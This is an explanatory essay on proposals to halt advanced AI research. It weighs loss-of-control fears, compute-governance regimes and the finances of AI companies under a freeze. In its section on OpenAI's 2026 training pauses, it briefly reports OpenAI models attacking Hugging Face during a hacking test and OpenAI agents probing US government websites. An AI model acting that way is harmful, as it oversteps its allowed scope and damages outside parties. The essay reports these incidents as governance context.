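# Keeping AI narrow: the "dumb AI" option and whether it defeats its own aims

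## What the option proposes and what would count as failure

The "dumb AI" option is the proposal that society stop research towards more capable artificial intelligence and live with narrow systems, or with the systems it already has. Companies and governments would stop funding that research, but programs that filter spam, read X-rays or predict the shape of proteins would stay. The label is informal, and people who argue for such a policy usually call it a halt, a moratorium or a ban on research, or speak of building "tools".

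People who propose keeping AI narrow mainly fear losing control of it. In *Stop!*, a plea to the people building the most advanced systems, the technology investor Ralston (2026) warns of AI that rapidly improves itself until nobody can understand, test or control it. Haggstrom, in *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, lists three ways humanity might avoid being wiped out by AI. First, a technical obstacle could stop progress. Second, giving machines goals compatible with human welfare could turn out to be easy. Third, people with enough power could stop the race, either indefinitely or until someone shows that it is safe to continue. The dumb AI option belongs to the third route, which depends more on a political decision than on luck.

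Many critics think the danger is exaggerated. Some also argue that even if it is real, a society that took this route would lose what it meant to keep.

### The vocabulary

A narrow AI system is built for one task or a small family of tasks. Examples include email spam filters and AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that biologists use to predict protein structures. A general-purpose AI system handles many kinds of task without being rebuilt for each. For example, the same chatbot can draft a complaint to a landlord, explain a tax form and correct code.

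A tool answers or computes when asked, as a route planner does when a driver types in an address. An agent chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal. For example, an agent told to arrange a weekend in Lisbon for under 500 euros searches for flights, compares hotels, fills in the forms and pays. The same language model can be a tool or an agent, depending on the software around it and the permissions its user grants, so the distinction is harder to write into law than it seems.

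Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. Like a remote colleague, it could do an office's accounts one week and handle a contract dispute the next. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all such work. The chess program on a phone already far exceeds every grandmaster, but only at chess.

Researchers set these thresholds at different heights. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), puts AGI at roughly the level of the median human and superintelligence above what tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts could achieve in ten years of work on a single problem. It does not count AlphaFold as a superintelligence, because AlphaFold surpasses people in only one domain. A narrow system can still be better at its job than any human, so "dumb" is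 a poor word even for the systems that the option would keep.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

The word "dumb" fits the general systems now in use even less well. Genewein and colleagues list some of what AI had already done when they wrote. OpenAI's systems had constructed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, showing that solutions can break down in finite time in a version of the problem with an outside force. AI had proposed a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, on the limits of quantum computers' advantage, in a form that a computer can check line by line. It had translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. It had also autonomously found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel.

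AI companies also use these systems for their own work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told prospective shareholders in October 2026 that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Genewein and colleagues still do not count current models as AGI because, they write, the models outdo humans in many respects but are not yet general enough.

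If governments stopped research this month but left existing systems running, people would go on using general-purpose agents that can do weeks of skilled programming and original mathematics, and those agents would probably become cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, so a job costing $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Their estimate combines hardware that improves by about 1.5 times a year with algorithms that improve by about three times, and a strict ban on research might stop much of the algorithmic improvement. With hardware gains alone, the same job would still cost close to $90 million after six years.

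### Two forms of the option

"Stop research and use only narrow systems" runs together two policies.

Under a freeze, existing AI systems stay in use and research on more capable ones stops. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes such a regime. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence. In his scheme, states cap the computation used in any training run, the process that produces a model. They also move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, restrict research that would raise general capabilities, and check that other states do the same. Inference, the computation that runs a model for users, continues on existing models.

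A narrow-only rule would let developers keep building and improving specialised systems but bar them from building general, autonomous ones. The physicist Anthony Aguirre defends a version of this rule in *Keep The Future Human*, proposing powerful AI tools for scientists in place of AGI.

Under a freeze, a company could keep selling an existing chatbot that answers questions on any subject and runs errands on the web. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI research, write in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a ban need not take away modern chatbots or self-driving cars: "It's just that ChatGPT wouldn't change quite so often." A narrow-only rule, applied strictly, would forbid the same chatbot because it is general, and autonomous when it runs errands. The seller would have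 to withdraw it or reduce what it can do. A milder version of the rule might spare products already on the market and bar only their successors.

Actual proposals mix the two forms. Barnett would allow training with small computing budgets or for narrow, safe purposes, which brings his freeze close to a narrow-only rule with an exemption for old models. The distinction still matters because an objection can defeat one form but not the other. For example, if general-purpose chatbots turn out to be the main benefit of present AI, a strict narrow-only rule would lose that benefit, while a freeze would keep it.

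Both forms restrict research as well as large training runs, and many people find the restriction on research extreme. Scher and colleagues argue for it in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), because AI improves through both more computing power and better algorithms, so limiting only one lets progress continue through the other. Barnett, who bases his regime on this treaty, cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the low end, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 40 in five years, for a run of the same length; at the high end, it would take three in two years. Even the low estimate would make a fixed limit on computation ineffective within a decade. Yudkowsky and Soares draw the same conclusion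 in *Why a research ban?*, arguing that if ordinary consumer hardware could ever train powerful AI, the measures needed to prevent superintelligence would become onerous and would fail sooner.

### Four aims, and what failure means

Advocates of restraint differ in what they promise, but four aims recur in their writing, and it is fair to judge the option by them.

1. It should avoid the dangers of advanced AI.
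2. It should keep the benefits of present AI.
3. It should leave a working economy.
4. It should last.

None of the four requires that the policy do no harm. Ralston concedes that there may be short-term economic pain. Scher and colleagues hope that their restrictions on research will do negligible damage outside AI, but accept that the restrictions must be fairly broad within it. The policy could cause a bad year for technology shares without failing. It would fail if AI companies collapsed and took their services down with them, or if it caused a slump deep enough for voters to throw it out. To count as lasting, the halt has to hold until someone can show that continuing is safe. This condition, from Haggstrom, is a better test than any fixed number of years.

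The first two aims already conflict. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can do great harm itself or substantially help to build a successor that could. He permits inference on existing systems because he thinks they don't meet that definition. Yet Anthropic says its models now perform a growing part of its research. Once a model can automate AI research, Barnett argues, restrictions on human researchers become much less effective, and governments would have to monitor how people run models as well as how they train them. Monitoring use is far harder because a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Each month of delay before a freeze therefore adds to the benefits it would preserve, but also makes it less certain that the preserved systems are safe to keep running.

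To say that the option "fails on its own terms" is to say that it misses at least one of the four aims, whatever one thinks of the dangers of AI. Plenty of objections, good or bad, are of another kind. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, offers a clear example. The philosopher supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would bring medicine good enough to hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that launching superintelligence kills everybody at once. Launching it now then beats never launching it, in expected years of life, whenever

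(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, whenever *x* is below about 97%.

The 97% limit depends almost entirely on the figure of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same formula would put the limit at about 33%. Bostrom also counts only people who now exist, leaving future generations for another occasion. When he allows for safety research that reduces the risk over time, his models often favour a delay of some years. His argument is that people should want something other than what the option offers. Even if the 97% figure were right, it would not show that the option fails on its own terms, because nobody who proposes giving up superintelligence promises a life of 1,400 years.

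### The two arguments of the critics

The case that the option defeats itself comes down to two arguments. The first concerns the companies that make AI.

**Argument 1: without research, the AI companies fail and take the tools with them.**

- An AI company can charge well above the cost of running its model only while that model is better than the alternatives.
- It stays ahead only by research.
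- Without that margin, and without investors who are paying for the promise of the next model, it cannot meet its bills.
- Nobody else would take over the models and keep them running.
- So a society that ends the research loses the tools, and perhaps a good part of the economy that has grown up around them.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supported the second premise in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Amodei said that a company that served its current models and never trained another would have no demand, because it would fall behind. Patel guessed that its profits would last two months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as making a stronger claim, that the company will lose to its rivals unless its AI speeds up its own improvement. These remarks all describe one company stopping while its rivals continue.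 If a freeze bound every company, none would fall behind, so critics who use the argument against a general halt need other evidence for the second premise.

**Argument 2: without advanced AI, technology stalls and society stays exposed to other dangers.**

- Further progress in medicine, energy and other technologies needs AI more capable than today's.
- Neither specialised systems nor human researchers with present tools can make up for its absence.
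- A society whose technology stalls remains exposed to dangers that better technology would have removed.
- So the option exchanges one set of dangers for another, and leaves a stagnant economy besides.

Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* applies the third premise to vaccines, arguing that a ban meant to keep AI from helping someone create a pathogen might also block the AI that would design a universal vaccine. It makes the same point about asteroids, runaway climate change and the collapse of supply chains. Bostrom adds that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and he expects the risk from powerful technologies other than AI to grow.

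The option could still succeed on its own terms even if every premise of this second argument is true. Its first aim is to avoid the dangers of advanced AI, and a pandemic is a different danger. Slower progress counts as failure only if it stops the economy from working, or if people abandon the halt because they are tired of stagnation or frightened by some other threat.

The restrainers answer both arguments briefly. Ralston replies to the first that the world has only begun to use today's models, so spreading them can make up for the pain of stopping, though he gives no figures. Aguirre replies to the second that human scientists with powerful tools can greatly speed up research without AGI, and he accepts the later arrival of cures as "a real cost". *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that regulating one industry does not stop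 progress in all the others. Scher and colleagues respond to the doubt that any halt could last by proposing that states jointly limit computing power and research and inspect one another's compliance.

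## Anthropic and OpenAI: could an AI company survive without research?

According to *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, have both suggested that each AI model earns enough to cover its own research and development. On this view, the companies lose money only because they are already paying for the next model. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and then earns $2 billion more than it costs to run. If the company spends $5 billion on a successor in the same year, it reports a loss of $3 billion, even though the model has earned back twice its development cost. If AI companies work like this, a freeze would make them profitable almost at once, because they would have no successor to pay for.

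### GPT-5's four months as flagship

Sevilla and colleagues work with Epoch AI, a research group that has commercial ties to both companies. They tested the claim on GPT-5, OpenAI's main model from 7 August to 11 December 2025. They had no financial figures for individual models, so they counted everything OpenAI sold in those four months, including older models. They compiled their data from press reports, OpenAI's own statements and visa filings that list salaries.

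OpenAI's revenue was about $6 billion and inference cost about $4 billion, leaving a gross profit of about $2 billion. Its gross margin was around 30%, compared with 60 to 80% for a typical software company. The staff who ran and sold the models cost about another $1 billion, sales and marketing $0.5 billion, and legal, office and administrative costs $0.2 billion. OpenAI therefore roughly broke even before research costs. It had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch.

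How long would GPT-5 have needed to earn that back?

$2 billion ÷ 4 months = $0.5 billion a month

$5 billion ÷ $0.5 billion a month = 10 months

OpenAI replaced GPT-5 in December, after four months. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three. Under a freeze, no such rival would have appeared, and GPT-5 could have stayed on sale past June 2026.

The payback time varies considerably with the inputs. Epoch's 90% range for the gross margin, 25% to 45%, gives seven to 13 months. If all of the roughly $15 billion OpenAI spent on research in 2025 is counted as a cost of GPT-5, the payback time is two and a half years. No way of dividing the research spending among models is obviously right, since some of it went into earlier models and some will help later ones.

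Even so, the ten-month figure makes OpenAI look healthier than it was, because gross profit doesn't subtract the cost of operating staff, marketing and offices. Those expenses use up the entire gross profit, so OpenAI would never recoup the $5 billion. Microsoft also reportedly takes about 20% of OpenAI's revenue, or some $1.2 billion over the period. Sevilla and colleagues leave this out of their margins because it divides revenue between two companies and isn't a cost of running AI. But OpenAI still has to pay it, and would therefore have lost roughly $0.3 billion a month even without spending on research.

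On the other hand, a company can survive without recouping any of the $5 billion, which is gone whether or not research continues. The investors who provided it would be disappointed, but the service can keep running as long as revenue covers its ongoing costs.

A frozen OpenAI could also have done better than break even. Epoch estimates that free users accounted for 40 to 50% of its inference spending, so they cost it almost $2 billion in those four months. It could have limited their use or shown them advertisements, which Sevilla and colleagues thought might bring in $2 billion to $15 billion a year without any new users. Running costs would probably fall too. If better hardware alone made inference 1.5 times cheaper in a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, $4 billion of computing would cost about $2.7 billion, and the saving would just about cover Microsoft's share.

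OpenAI's revenue and losses have both grown since then. The Chinese financial site 金融界, in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), cites the *Wall Street Journal* as reporting that OpenAI had $10 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, excluding another $2.6 billion in stock-based pay. If its products still roughly break even before research, as they did in GPT-5's time, then research accounts for nearly the whole loss and a freeze would end it. That assumption is very uncertain because it relies on year-old estimates.

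### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's finances require less guesswork because the company had to publish accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research, or about four dollars on future models for every dollar spent running present ones.

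Taken at face value, these figures give a gross margin of about 85%. In December 2025, Anthropic was projecting about 40%. An improvement that large in half a year is a little suspicious, and the $2.4 billion may leave out part of the cost of serving customers. Kahn also reports that the company says it earns more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on computing. That would put total computing costs for the half-year below about $8 billion, but $2.4 billion and $9.7 billion add up to about $12 billion. Perhaps the $9.7 billion includes research costs other than computing, or the ratio covers a different period.

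Under both readings, Anthropic would have made a profit without research. Its operating loss for the half-year was $693 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Without $9.7 billion of research spending, that loss would have been a profit of about $9 billion. If all computing cost only $8 billion, research accounted for less than $6 billion of it, and the profit would have been closer to $5 billion. A frozen company would also save the salaries of researchers it no longer needed.

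The third quarter was much the same. Revenue rose to $17.0 billion, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million. It blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing rented on short-term contracts, at much higher prices than it pays under long ones, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching scheme. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

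The quarter's net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge, as Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Anthropic had borrowed through notes that convert into shares, and as the company became more valuable, the notes became a larger liability on paper. If its value had fallen, the same accounting rule would have produced a gain.

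Anthropic also has plenty of money. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion raised. Nolan gives $146.6 billion at the end of September, including a credit line. The November share sale raised $81 billion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). Anthropic may not have received all of it, because existing shareholders could sell in the same offering and keep the proceeds (Anthropic, 2026, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*).

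So far, it looks like the company could stop research and do very well, but it can't easily stop paying for the computers.

### The $895 billion of commitments

By early November 2026 Anthropic had signed purchase agreements and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) that about $447.5 billion falls due by the end of 2030, including $69.8 billion in the first 12 months, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

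A take-or-pay contract obliges the buyer to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. EconoTimes reports that some of Anthropic's long-term contracts have take-or-pay terms or minimum purchases, but gives no total for them. It also reports that contracts worth about $213.8 billion either include a right to terminate or depend on conditions that must be met before they start. That leaves about $682 billion with no obvious way to exit, which is a rough ceiling on the take-or-pay and minimum-purchase commitments.

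Anthropic's computing deal with SpaceX shows how far a headline figure can exceed the firm commitment behind it. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, nearly $45 billion in all. But either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), so Anthropic is only committed to about three months of payments at a time, or $3.75 billion.

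A simple sum gives the scale of the whole burden:

$895 billion ÷ 10 years ≈ $90 billion a year

$17 billion × 4 quarters = $68 billion a year

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue would fall about $22 billion a year short of its computing contract payments, before paying any employees. This assumes that the payments are spread evenly over ten years, that revenue stays constant, that the contracts supply all the computing Anthropic needs, and that it cannot cancel or resell any of it. The result is sensitive to these assumptions. For example, without the $213.8 billion of looser contracts, the yearly bill drops to $68 billion, which equals the revenue.

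Ten years is only a convenient round number. Here is the timetable that EconoTimes reports, with yearly averages worked out from it:

| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $70 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7 billion | $116 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $448 billion | $30 billion |

The financially dangerous years are 2028 to 2030. If revenue stayed at $68 billion a year, Anthropic would take in about $289 billion by the end of 2030 and owe $447.5 billion, a gap of roughly $158 billion. Its reserves, its credit line and all the proceeds of the share sale would come to about $228 billion, enough to fill the gap and leave around $16 billion a year for salaries and all other expenses. From 2031, the computing bill would be less than half of revenue.

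So a frozen Anthropic might survive, but with little money to spare. If its revenue fell by a third, the gap would grow to about $255 billion and the money would run out before 2031. The table leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under contracts that name no fixed sum.

An end to growth would hurt Anthropic, and research matters mainly because it has produced that growth. The company told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Some of its funding also depends on growth, since Google can tie $30 billion of its promised money to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Revenue would have to rise by about 70% to cover the peak years from sales alone, which isn't absurd for a company whose revenue rose by 47% in the third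 quarter. People could keep finding new uses for an unchanged model, but Anthropic credits its growth to new models and products, and nobody knows how much of it would continue without them.

The company's suppliers would have reasons to bargain. A supplier whose data centre nobody else wants may do better to accept half the rent than to push its tenant into bankruptcy. But the lower rent could create a separate and possibly worse problem for the lenders who financed the data centres.

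### One company stops alone

A company that stopped research while its rivals continued would save money at first but then start to lose customers. Anthropic's customers could leave quickly. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and Kahn notes that many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract.

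OpenAI offers some evidence of how fast this happens. Its revenue grew by almost 50% between the second and third quarters of 2026. Then it released GPT-6.2, which customers found disappointing. Landymore, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of November was $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had hoped for. OpenAI defended itself by pointing to its advertising and cybersecurity businesses (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*).

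One unpopular model apparently stopped OpenAI's growth within weeks, but sales did not collapse. Anthropic's quarterly growth also slowed, from 144% to 47%, in the third quarter, when its models compared less well with OpenAI's in Mowshowitz's judgement. Customers' first reaction to a weaker model seems to be to stop increasing their spending. Profits would therefore probably last longer than the two months Patel guessed, at least for a company that starts level with its rivals. A company that fell a full year behind would surely lose much more.

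Anthropic says it will not slow down alone. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company will admit outside evaluators on its own initiative but thinks slowing development achieves nothing unless the whole industry does it. Amodei has therefore asked for legislation that would bind every leading company. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its work affects. This gives it some freedom to accept lower profits, but that freedom would be of little use if its customers went to OpenAI.

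OpenAI did unilaterally stop training twice in 2026, though only briefly. The first halt came after OpenAI models taking a hacking test in July attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, attributed the slowdown to that attack and to early evidence that the company's forthcoming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. By then, OpenAI had suspended reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold.

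The second halt came on 25 September, after OpenAI's agents behaved unexpectedly on American government websites. In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, an Associated Press report, Condon (2026) quotes OpenAI's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI expected to have to pause again. Reuters reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) that OpenAI said on 23 October that training had resumed with tighter security and no internet access, so the halt lasted about four weeks at most.

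Condon gives no dollar figure for the cost of the halts. The Chinese business reporter 刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, describes the time lost and extra computing used after the August announcement. Altman still expected to release new models soon but said the pause would affect later ones. OpenAI's new monitoring used extra computing equal to about 20% of that used for the inference it covered.

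Both pauses began in the third quarter, when revenue rose from $6.7 billion to $10 billion. That is weak evidence that pauses don't hurt revenue, because customers were paying for models that OpenAI had already trained. Any damage would come later, when a delayed model failed to appear. Revenue was flat in October and November, but Landymore's sources blame the poor reception of GPT-6.2, which the pauses may or may not have contributed to. The pauses also lasted only a few weeks, and smaller experiments continued, so they are a poor guide to what would happen if research ended for good.

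Halting research may help sales at first. In September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan because it was short of computing capacity for existing ones (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A company that is turning customers away could sell them the capacity it no longer needs for training.

### Every company stops together

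Under a general freeze, customers tired of Claude could switch to ChatGPT, but no company could offer them a model a generation better. GPT-5 would have lasted beyond its ten months, for as long as people wanted to use it.

In a Semafor column, *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) suggests that spending billions to build the biggest and most capable models may not be the best sales pitch. Anthropic's half-year accounts give this view some support. Without research spending, the company would have made a profit of $5 billion or more instead of a small loss, provided that customers stayed and it could get out of its computing contracts.

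The opposite view is that competition would reduce the profit, because companies would have to win customers with lower prices instead of better models. Price cuts on new versions and discounts for large customers already took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters, and Nolan suspects pressure from cheaper rivals. That is small compared with revenue of $17 billion, but companies would compete harder on price if they had little else to compete on.

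If usage had stayed the same, a one-third price cut during GPT-5's four months would have wiped out OpenAI's gross profit. If the $2.4 billion figure is right, Anthropic could have cut its prices by about 85% in the first half of 2026 before it lost money serving customers. A much smaller cut would have left it unable to meet its commitments.

A freeze would give sellers a protection they lack today by stopping newcomers from training a model as good as theirs. The few companies that already had one would share the market. Sevilla and colleagues point out that profits are often high in an oligopoly, where customers have few alternatives. New York's taxi medallions worked in a similar way, because the city limited the number of cabs and the right to operate one was very valuable for decades.

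Spare capacity would push prices down again. A company that has to pay for a data centre whether or not it uses it gains from almost any sale, like an airline with empty seats an hour before take-off. If several companies had no training to do and years of take-or-pay contracts left, they would probably start a price war. It would be worst in the first few years, when Anthropic's payments are also highest. Established companies could perhaps earn good profits from frozen models in the 2030s, but some might not last that long under their present owners.

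### Everyone stops, but open-weight models stay free to copy

An open-weight model has published parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The Chinese company DeepSeek has released several. If these models stayed free to copy under a freeze, any firm with a data centre could offer them without paying to develop them. The price would fall to roughly the cost of computing plus a small margin.

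If the margin had been 10% and open-weight models had been as good as the best closed ones, OpenAI would have taken in about $4.4 billion during GPT-5's four months against running costs of $5.7 billion. It would have lost $1.3 billion without doing any research. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 would have been about $2.6 billion, 84% below the actual figure. Lower prices would attract more use, and some customers would pay extra for security, support and a vendor they can hold legally liable, as many companies pay for versions of the free Linux operating system. But the extra revenue seems very unlikely to cover $70 billion of computing in the first year.

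Closed models could still command a higher price if they were better, so a lot depends on whether the freeze preserved their lead. Developers of open-weight models can narrow that lead by distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one, which takes much less computation than building the stronger model did. A freeze that capped only large training runs would still allow distillation, and the companies' advantage might disappear in a year or two. If the rules also covered distillation and inspectors could detect it, the advantage could last as long as the freeze.

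The critics' argument is most convincing here as it applies to the companies, but the same outcome would be rather good for users. They could get capable AI from dozens of suppliers at close to the cost of running it, and they would not lose it if one supplier went bankrupt. Keeping the benefits of present AI does not depend on Anthropic or OpenAI making a profit.

### Bankruptcy without the loss of the models

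The argument's fourth and weakest premise is that nobody would take over a failed company's models and keep them running. A trained model is a set of files that works equally well after its owner goes bankrupt. American bankruptcy law allows a company to abandon many contracts it can't afford, leaving the suppliers to claim damages alongside the other creditors. A buyer could therefore acquire the models without most of the $895 billion of commitments, and wouldn't have to recoup the cost of the research either.

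This has happened with other expensive technology. Iridium spent about $5 billion on a satellite phone network and went bankrupt in 1999, within a year of opening for business. The original investors lost nearly everything. New owners bought the network for about $25 million. At that price they could run it at a profit, and people still make calls through Iridium satellites.

A buyer of Claude would start in a better position than the buyer of Iridium did, because the service already has customers who pay far more than it costs to run. On Kahn's figures, the buyer would have paid $2.4 billion to serve customers in the first half of 2026 and received $16.3 billion. Even if prices had fallen by three quarters, it would have received about $4 billion. OpenAI's products in GPT-5's time would have been a less attractive purchase, since they only broke even before research costs, but a new owner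 could have cut the free service or filled it with advertisements. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are obvious candidates to buy Claude, since they own data centres on which it already runs.

A sale could still go wrong. The engineers who know how to operate the models might leave during the bankruptcy, and customers would need some assurance that the service would not end suddenly. Thieves might find it easier to copy the model files from a company that was laying off its security staff. The freeze could also hinder the sale, because a regime that keeps powerful models in monitored data centres would have to approve the buyer and the transfer. If the authorities refused every buyer or took months to decide, users could lose the tools.

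## Data-centre debt: what a halt would do to the wider economy

If a buyer took over Claude without Anthropic's computing contracts, the companies that built the data centres would still have to pay for them. Their losses could spread to people who have never used a chatbot.

Suppose Anthropic promises to rent computing power for several years. Because of that promise, a cloud company such as Google or Amazon builds a data centre, paying part of the cost by selling bonds to pension funds and insurers. It orders chips from Nvidia, which orders them from factories in Taiwan, and signs up for electricity, so a utility builds a power plant. All of these firms and lenders have committed money because they expect AI companies to keep buying computing power. If research stopped, Anthropic would need much less of it, at least at first, and the firms and lenders would all earn less than they had planned.

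An estimate from early 2026, reported in Gizmodo's *AI Added 'Basically Zero' To US Economic Growth Last Year*, put technology companies' spending on data centres that year at roughly $700 billion, a little over 2% of American GDP. The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), that is about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings.

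The Bank also estimates the hyperscalers' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion. This total adds leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup credit to their existing debt (EconoTimes, *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure*, 2026). A halt would cost them far less, because they could pay many of these bills with income from advertising, shopping and ordinary cloud services.

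The Bank worries more about how the debts connect. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area is increasingly likely to spread to another. In one example of circular financing, Google has promised to invest in Anthropic, which pays Google for computing. If Anthropic failed, Google would lose both an investment and a customer. An insurer that held bonds from a cloud company, a chip maker and a data-centre operator might think it had spread its risk, even though all three depend on AI. But the Bank adds that trouble in one market has so far spread little to others, and that the British financial system has been resilient.

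### How much of American growth comes from AI

Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that American business investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter of 2026. The whole economy grew at 3.4%, on the first official estimate. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, calculates that technology investment accounted for 50.2% of American growth over the year to the second quarter. This figure doesn't subtract imports, so it doesn't show that AI produced most of the growth.

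GDP measures what a country produces:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose a company builds a data centre in Ohio for $100 million and spends $60 million of that on servers from Taiwan. American investment rises by $100 million and imports rise by $60 million, so GDP rises by only $40 million.

Subtracting imports greatly reduces AI's measured contribution to growth. Economists at the Federal Reserve estimate that AI spending added about 0.73 percentage points to growth of 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026, or roughly a third of it. Imported computers and parts alone had taken off 0.45 points, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). In the third quarter, imports of computers and chips roughly offset investment in computers and software, the economist Menzie Chinn shows in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports,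 Revised* (2026). That quarter may be unrepresentative, since Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) links the surge in imports to American tariffs due in December. For 2025, Goldman Sachs put AI's contribution to growth at "basically zero".

So a halt would cost the United States less than the headline investment figures suggest. If it cut the $700 billion in half, and half of the lost spending would have gone on imports, American output would fall by about $175 billion, or a little over 0.5%. Foreign suppliers would lose the other $175 billion, and Asian exporters would suffer badly. South Korea's exports in September were more than 80% higher than a year earlier, and ifeng's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), relaying *Wall Street Journal* reporting, describes an export boom across Asia that hides weak consumption.

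People spend more when their shares go up, and Bivens, in *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, thinks this wealth effect is probably larger than the effect of construction. According to Chinn in Econbrowser's *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026), growth would have been about two thirds of a percentage point lower if American households had become no richer in 2026. That would have taken only about a 7% fall in share prices in the second half of the year. AI shares would surely fall by more than 7% in a halt.

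The AI boom also takes workers and materials away from other industries. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, cites widespread reports of businesses that cannot find construction workers, and notes that investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. Housing investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter. After a halt, some electricians and builders could go back to working on houses and factories, though this would take time and the work might be in a different town.

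### Official estimates of a crash

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what a legal halt to AI research would cost, but several institutions have modelled a crash in AI shares.

| Scenario | What happens | Effect on the world economy |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, October 2025 | AI shares fall moderately and credit tightens | Growth 0.4% lower |
| OECD, December 2026 | Shares fall while energy prices stay high | Growth 0.7 points lower in 2027 and 0.6 points lower in 2028 |
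| IMF, October 2026 | The AI boom turns into a bust | Growth up to 1.3 points lower in 2028 |
| Bloomberg, December 2026 | American shares fall 20% and data-centre investment pauses | GDP 1.3% lower in the first year |

The IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026) gives the mildest scenario and warns that the losses would grow if technology investment fell sharply. The OECD's scenario is not its main forecast, as AIAIAI.FYI's *OECD lifts 2026 global growth to 3.2%* (2026) notes, and energy prices cause part of the damage. The IMF likewise presents its October 2026 bust as a possibility and doesn't say how likely it is.

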